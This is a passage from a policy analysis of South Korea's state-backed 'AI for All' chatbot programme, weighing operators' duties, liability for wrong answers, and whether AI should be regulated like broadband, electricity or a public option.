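Kim Won-bae asks who should decide which features are free. A private company normally decides this itself. Here, if operators restrict the free service because costs rise, people will blame the government. If the government insists on more free features, it will interfere with the companies' prices and designs. Kim sees this as a reason for the state to do less. He describes the problem fairly, but the state can't avoid it by leaving the decision to the companies, because that decision determines what people have a right to.

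The plan to move chips towards popular services gives operators a little more reason to keep their free versions good. An operator with a poor free version would lose users, and then chips, to the other two. Few people would bother with a Korean service that was worse than ChatGPT's free version, either. But this competition only protects features that many users want. An agent that helps with an obscure disability benefit may matter a great deal to a few thousand people without affecting any operator's share of the chips.

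The ministry could most easily decide what should be free for the public-service agents, by including everything a person needs to deal with a public office. A chatbot's essential functions are harder to define. One workable rule would be to treat a function as essential once the leading foreign services offer it free. AI for All would then give Koreans at least as much as they could get free elsewhere, but this falls well short of Bae's promise of something close to a paid service.

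### If an operator leaves or an answer is wrong

Suppose KT decides in 2031 that its service will never make money and tells the ministry it is shutting the service down. Its users could still get free AI from the other two operators, SK Telecom and Kakao. They might lose their settings and past conversations, but for most people the closure would be only an inconvenience.

The ministry has thought more about weak operators than about ones that want to leave. Lee Jong-geun said it should consider choosing a new company after an annual review if a service had very few users. The threat of losing chips and money should influence only operators that want to stay. The promise to keep essential functions free also matters most after public support ends, when the ministry will have nothing left to withhold. It could prepare now by holding back part of each consortium's 10 billion won a year until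 the operator had given long notice and helped its users move.

A wrong answer could harm a person more than a closure. Kim Jang-kyom gave the example of an older person who asks how to receive the basic pension and gets bad advice, according to Seo and Ahn (2026), in *[2026 국감] "모두의 AI 오류 피해 누가 배상하나"*. The pension is normally payable only from the month someone applies. If a chatbot wrongly told a woman she didn't qualify, and she learned of the mistake six months later, she would have lost six months of pension.

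Lee Jong-geun had said in July that operators were responsible for errors and for protecting users' data, though the government would watch closely how they used it. Kim was not satisfied, because each service combines several companies and models, so the woman might not know whether KT, Upstage or a partner with outdated data was at fault. Kim also cited the National Assembly's research service, which concluded that the state could hardly compensate users directly. Kim said people might expect it to, because the government leads the programme and named it.

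Bae answered that every service had an operator, however many models it used, and promised to make the companies' shares of responsibility clear. This helps the woman if she can complain to one company, which must deal with her claim and then recover the money from its partners. If the partners only agree on how to divide a loss among themselves, she still has to prove that the chatbot misled her and that she was right to trust it. An operator could reply that it had told her to check the answer on the government's website.

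The government could offer a better remedy without paying for every mistake a chatbot makes. If an agent connected to official systems wrongly tells someone that she doesn't qualify for a pension, the pension office could treat the day she asked as the day she applied. She would then get the money she was entitled to, and the operator's log would be her main evidence.

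## Whether AI is being treated as a public utility

Many foreign commentators have compared AI for All to electricity and broadband, services whose customers can complain to a regulator if a supplier treats them badly. PYMNTS, a payments news site, said in *South Korea Turns AI Into a Public Utility* (2026) that the country would provide AI "in the same way it already provides broadband and public education". Han (2026) collected more examples in *Can AI be a public utility?*, written for the *Korea Times*. The *Wall Street Journal* presented South Korea as the first state to make a major attempt to turn generative AI into a public utility, and Luis Felipe Gutman, a venture capital investor, likened the programme to water and electricity.

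PYMNTS compares AI to both broadband and schooling, which South Korea provides in very different ways. The state pays for primary schools and charges parents nothing. KT and its competitors sell broadband, and the state makes sure that every home can buy it from some company. The comparison doesn't make clear whether AI is now supposed to be a free public service or a paid private one that nobody may be refused.

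Pranab Baruah, a technology policy expert whom Han quotes, called the programme "essentially an industrial policy" because of its quotas for Korean models. Unlike the rules for a utility, which mainly protect customers, those quotas mainly protect developers.

### What Lee and Kim compared AI with

On 16 July 2026, five days before Kim's post, President Lee told a policy briefing that AI was "almost on the same level of significance" as the invention of fire and electricity, as Asia Business Daily's *President Lee* (2026) reports. He was talking about how much AI will change civilisation and why South Korea should get ahead of other countries, not about who should supply AI or at what price. According to PYMNTS, the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, called AI for All the "calculator and computer of the AI era", which compares it to products people buy rather than to a public utility.

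In Financial News's translation, Kim himself compared AI with primary education and public health. The Korean quotations in NewsTomato and in Seo Young-sang's report contain no comparison with broadband, water or power, but they also omit the sentence about schools, so he may still have made such a comparison. They do include his remark that the state should leave making, selling and using AI to the market, which fits badly with the utility label. In a 5 July post, Moon reports, Kim wrote that building the power grid was the state's work, but he was discussing the grid as something AI companies need, not as a model for how citizens should get AI.

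### What makes a service a utility

A public utility is an essential service whose provider, public or private, must by law serve everyone on regulated terms. The idea predates electric power. English courts held that innkeepers could not turn away travellers who could pay, since a traveller at nightfall might have nowhere else to go. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the US Supreme Court let Illinois cap the prices charged by Chicago's grain warehouses. The warehouses were private, but a huge share of the region's grain had to pass through them.

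Economists usually justify such rules by pointing to natural monopoly, which exists when one company can supply a whole market more cheaply than two could. Suppose a cable network in a village of 100 homes costs 1 million won a month to maintain, plus 5,000 won for each home it serves. One company can cover its costs by charging each home 15,000 won. If a second company builds its own network and takes half the homes, each company has to recover 1 million won from 50 customers, so the cost rises to 25,000 won per home. One network is cheaper, but its owner could charge far more than 15,000 won without losing customers to a competitor.

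Governments respond by regulating the company's prices and requiring it to accept any customer who will pay, treat similar customers alike and keep supplying them even when it would rather stop. In return, governments normally let the company charge enough to cover its costs, and often protect it from competitors.

AI has some of the same economics as a utility. If a developer spends 300 billion won a year on training models, the cost is 60,000 won per user with 5 million users, but only 6,000 won with 50 million. However, developers can find users all over the world, so there is room for several large companies. A competitor doesn't have to lay a second network of cables, and it can avoid much of the training cost by starting from someone else's published model. Serving each extra user also takes processors, so the cost per user doesn't fall as steeply with size as it does for a cable network.

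### Broadband

South Korea made broadband a universal service on 1 January 2020. The Telecommunications Business Act defines a universal service as a basic telecommunications service that every user can get anywhere, at any time, for a reasonable charge. The Act leaves the list of these services to a presidential decree, so the government could add broadband without a new law from the National Assembly.

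The science ministry named KT as the provider and set the speed at 100 megabits per second. Britain's broadband guarantee, which started the same year, guaranteed 10. KT has to connect people in buildings where no company offers broadband, such as remote farmhouses. These customers pay for service as others do, though the cable to their building may cost far more than they will ever pay. When the scheme began, telecoms companies with annual revenue of at least 30 billion won shared 60 per cent of KT's losses from these connections. KT bears the rest, so it has a reason to keep the cost of each connection down.

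If KT turned the farmer away, she could complain to the ministry or go to the communications regulator's dispute mediation committee. Article 3 of the Act forbids telecoms companies to refuse service without good reason. The universal service rules are more valuable to her because they oblige KT to build a line it would otherwise have no interest in building.

KT also leads one of the three AI for All consortia. If it refused the same farmer an AI account, she could perhaps rely on Article 3 again, because the Act also covers many online services as "value-added" telecommunications. But Article 3 only restricts a company from refusing services it has decided to offer, so it doesn't oblige KT to run an AI service or keep it free.

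### Electricity

The Korea Electric Power Corporation (KEPCO) sells nearly all the electricity that Korean households use. The state owns just over half of the company, partly through the Korea Development Bank, and private investors own the rest. Under the Electric Utility Act, KEPCO may refuse to supply a customer only for reasons set out in a decree. The minister responsible for energy must approve its prices and other terms after the Electricity Commission reviews them. The commission also rules on disputes between KEPCO and its customers.

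The Act's rules set numerical standards for quality. A 220-volt household supply may vary by no more than 13 volts in either direction, so a customer with a voltmeter can check whether KEPCO is meeting its duty.

KEPCO charges households more per unit as they use more, and in recent years the highest band has cost about two and a half times as much as the lowest. Households on livelihood or medical benefits get a discount of up to 16,000 won a month, or 20,000 in summer. When a household falls behind on its bills, KEPCO often fits a device that limits the supply to 660 watts instead of disconnecting the home. That is enough for lights, a small refrigerator and a television, but not an air conditioner.

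This limited supply is a better model for Kim's guaranteed minimum of computing than anything in AI for All. The amount is definite, anyone can check it, and the supply continues when the customer can't pay.

Regulating prices can also leave a utility with heavy losses. When fuel prices rose sharply in 2022, the government held tariffs well below KEPCO's costs. This kept electricity cheap for Korean households, but KEPCO made an operating loss of about 32.7 trillion won that year and had to borrow heavily to supply it.

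### AI for All beside broadband and electricity

| | Broadband | Electricity | AI for All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | KT, where no other company offers it | KEPCO | Consortia led by SK Telecom, Kakao and KT |
| Duty to serve | Statute and decree | Statute | Operators' agreements with the ministry, and perhaps the general ban on unjustified refusals |
| Price | The customer pays a reasonable charge, with discounts for some groups | The customer pays a tariff that a minister approves, with discounts for some groups | Essential functions are free, and operators may charge for others |
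| Funding | Customers' bills, with telecoms companies sharing losses | Customers' bills | Public chips and money, operators' investment, premium sales and advertising |
| Quality standard | 100 megabits per second | Fixed limits on voltage and frequency | Quotas for Korean models, but no published minimum for the answers |
| Continuity | A standing legal duty | A standing legal duty | Funding planned to 2030, and a promise to keep essential functions free afterwards |
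| Remedy | Ministry, regulator or court | Electricity Commission or court | Operator, consumer agency or court, and perhaps telecoms mediation |

AI for All offers users better terms on price than either utility. Utilities usually charge even for essential services and give poor customers discounts, so someone with no money would be much better off under AI for All's current terms, though these may not last.

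But a utility's prices also affect how the company sees its customers. KEPCO normally earns more when it supplies another household or when a customer uses more electricity. When a user asks an AI for All operator another hundred questions, the operator has to pay for the computing but earns nothing unless she sees advertisements or buys a premium function. It therefore has a reason to discourage its most expensive users slightly. The ministry's plan to hand out chips according to use from March 2027 would partly correct this, because the state would in effect pay for the extra questions.

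Regulators also have much less leverage when the price is zero. A company that can't raise its price can still earn more by lowering quality, adding advertisements or collecting more data. An AI operator can switch the customers who pay least to a smaller model, whereas KEPCO can't easily sell worse electricity to its lowest-paying customers.

The legal basis differs even more. The duties of KT and KEPCO come from public statutes and decrees, and the government would have to amend these openly to remove the duties. AI for All rests on the terms of a bidding contest and on agreements that the ministry planned to sign in September (Nam, 2026, *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public*). An agreement can bind an operator to detailed duties while it runs, but the ministry and the operator can change it or let it expire without users having a say.

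SK Telecom's old 2G mobile network is an example of what the law can add. The company applied to close it in November 2019, when it still had several hundred thousand customers, including people who didn't want to give up their old numbers. A company can't close a network of this kind without the science ministry's approval. The ministry inspected the network, asked for more information, and didn't approve the closure until June 2020. SK Telecom also had to offer the remaining customers discounts on new phones or monthly charges.

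The rules for value-added services are much lighter. If SK Telecom closed an AI assistant that counted as a value-added service, it would normally only have to give users 30 days' notice and report the closure to the ministry. So unless its AI for All agreement adds to these rules, SK Telecom's customers will have weaker protection for the assistant it runs over its phone lines than they had for an outdated phone network.

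The law has already moved towards utility duties for online services. In October 2022 a fire at a data centre took down KakaoTalk, and Kakao needed more than five days to restore all its services. Taxi drivers lost bookings and shops couldn't take payments. The National Assembly then extended disaster planning duties, which had applied mainly to telecoms networks and broadcasters, to the largest online services and data centres. Lawmakers acted because people depended on a free private app, and they could do the same for AI. However, those duties cover outages and don't stop a company from permanently withdrawing a service.

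Ahn also reports that, unlike with a utility, people will probably have to sign up separately for each of the three services. The ministry is considering a common brand and perhaps a shared entry point. A person who changes AI assistant may have to explain her health, work and family again, while a new electricity supplier needs no such information, so a duty to let users take their records with them would matter more here than it does for electricity.

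### The case for regulating AI as a utility

Two American law professors, Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, make the best-known argument for applying utility law to AI in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They divide the industry into layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. A few companies dominate some of these layers and often operate in several. A cloud company that also sells a chatbot, for example, could charge competing chatbot companies more for computing or make them wait for it.

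Narechania and Sitaraman want governments to borrow from the laws governing railways, telephones and electricity. A rule of equal treatment would make a cloud company serve its competitors on the same terms as its own chatbot. A stricter rule would forbid it from owning a chatbot. The United States did something similar in 1906, when it banned railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves.

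South Korea has a similar problem with access to apps and public records. *Korea to debut gov't-backed AI agents, heating up competition with Pickle* (Nam, 2026) describes Pickle, a private agent that has quickly gained users by doing everyday tasks for them. It will soon compete with three free, government-backed agents. If the state railway let those three book train tickets but not Pickle, Pickle might lose its customers even if it were the better agent. Under a utility rule, the railway would have to accept any agent that met the same security standard.

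Kakao could face the same question about KakaoTalk. It plans to let outside developers connect specialised agents to its service, as Seo Hyo-bin (서효빈, 2026) reports in *SKT 전화 vs KT 생활서비스 vs 카카오 카톡·…'모두의 AI' 3사3색*. Kakao chose to do this for commercial reasons, and it could later favour its own agents. An equal-treatment rule would prevent that, and would also help keep the market open to newcomers, as Kim wants.

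The most common objection is that AI has too many competing suppliers to be a utility. A Korean who dislikes ChatGPT can switch to Gemini, Claude or several Korean services in a few minutes. This is a good argument against regulating chatbot prices, but it doesn't settle the matter for the whole industry, because competition can be strong in one layer and weak in another. Competition among a few companies also may not protect customers. In the 1870s, the nine firms that controlled Chicago's grain warehouses agreed on prices with one another.

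AI for All looks rather odd as utility policy because the government has intervened most visibly in chatbots, the layer where people already have the most choice. Utility rules would suit chips much better, but the programme runs on Nvidia's chips, and South Korea has little power to regulate an American company's prices. It could do more about cloud computing inside the country.

Another objection is that AI changes quickly. A standard for chatbots could be out of date before it came into force, whereas an electricity tariff can still make sense two years after a regulator approves it. Utility rules can also slow change. America's regulated telephone monopoly, AT&T, stopped customers from attaching other companies' equipment to its network until regulators overruled it in 1968. Adam Thierer, a critic of technology regulation, warned in *The Perils of Classifying Social Media Platforms as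 Public Utilities* (2012) that such rules tend to protect existing companies from new ones. His warning applies well to a programme that has chosen three large operators.

This objection is strongest against licences and price controls. A rule of equal treatment needs much less revision, because a regulator can ask whether the railway treats Pickle like the other agents without deciding how good any of them is. The Telecommunications Business Act requires the government to consider technological development when it decides what universal service includes. The government added broadband this way, long after telephones.

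Another objection is that AI services, unlike electricity, differ from one provider to another. SK Telecom will answer questions by phone and text and wants its AI to call restaurants that have no online booking, while KT is putting AI inside property and shopping sites. If a regulator made all three operators meet one detailed standard, people could lose the phone service that suits them best. But a person who asks about her pension needs a correct answer from any of them. It would make sense to set common standards for such tasks and leave the rest to the companies.

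### The public option

A government can also offer its own service and let people choose between it and private ones. *The Public Option* (2019), by Sitaraman and another law professor, Anne Alstott, defines a public option as a service that the government guarantees to everyone at a controlled price, and that can exist alongside private services. A public library is an example, because it lends books free without stopping anyone from buying them. A government can open a library without proving that bookshops are a monopoly, so the case for a public option avoids much of the dispute over natural monopoly.

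Several writers want a public option for AI. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders have argued for models built under public control, since private developers answer mainly to their investors. In *Public AI: Infrastructure for the Common Good* (2024), the Public AI Network, a group of researchers and technologists, calls for public access to AI, a public say in how it works, and results that remain permanently available to everyone. Switzerland has gone some way towards this with Apertus, a model released in September 2025 by two public universities and the national supercomputing centre. Its training data and methods are open to inspection.

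A public option can fail even if the argument for it is sound. A public model that falls two years behind commercial ones will have few users and still cost a great deal. People may also distrust a government-run chatbot, especially if officials could influence its answers about the president.

AI for All resembles a public option more than a utility. It is free and open to everyone, and people can keep using ChatGPT if they prefer. The government hopes to win them over with a better service, not by regulating the ones they already use. AsiaOne's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says* (2026) mentions help with taxes and obtaining official documents, which a public service is well placed to offer.

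Private companies own and run this public option. They keep their models and their customers, so a user who dislikes a change has no more say than she would with a commercial chatbot. The option largely lacks the public control and permanent availability that the Public AI Network demands.

A government can keep more control over private operators, as Seoul does with its buses. Since 2004, private companies have owned and run most of the city's buses, while the city sets the routes and fares and covers the companies' losses. A company therefore can't drop a hillside route just because few people use it. AI for All has private operators and public money too, but the ministry has no power over them as strong as the city's control over routes. Covering losses is also a financial risk for the government. It has made Seoul's bus companies safe investments, and private equity funds have bought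 several of them. If the ministry promised to cover every AI operator's losses, it could expect private equity funds to take a similar interest.

### What would make AI a utility in Korea

The most direct way to treat AI as a public utility would be to add it to the list of universal services, as the government did with broadband. The decree would have to name the company that must serve people nobody else serves, and set the required quality of service. The company could charge a reasonable price, with discounts for poor households, and still meet the Act's definition.

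Making AI a universal service would be harder than it was for broadband. The Act covers telecommunications, and a chatbot probably comes under its lighter rules for value-added services. The decree exempts providers of those services from universal service duties and from sharing the losses. The government could remove that exemption for large AI companies, but it would then have to decide whether OpenAI and Google should contribute. If they did, the United States would probably object, as it has to Korean proposals to charge American internet companies for network use. If they didn't, Korean companies would be paying for a duty that their strongest competitors did not share. A court might also doubt whether a decree about telecommunications can cover chatbots, so a new statute would be safer.

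The National Assembly could instead build on Article 17-2 of the AI Basic Act, which already lets the government help people who have difficulty using AI. Lawmakers would have to change "may" to "must", name a provider responsible for the service, give users a regulator to complain to, and require an operator to find a replacement before it stops providing the service. Funding the service from the state budget would avoid the argument over foreign companies, though the Assembly would have to approve the money every year.

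A utility law for every chatbot would be premature while people can switch easily and the products change quickly. The public-service agents are a better place to start. If the government closes its service counters and expects people to apply for their pensions through an agent, they can't switch to another provider. A statute could require the government to keep at least one free agent working for every benefit that people can claim online. It could also set a standard for accurate answers and give people the right to a decision from an official when the agent fails them.
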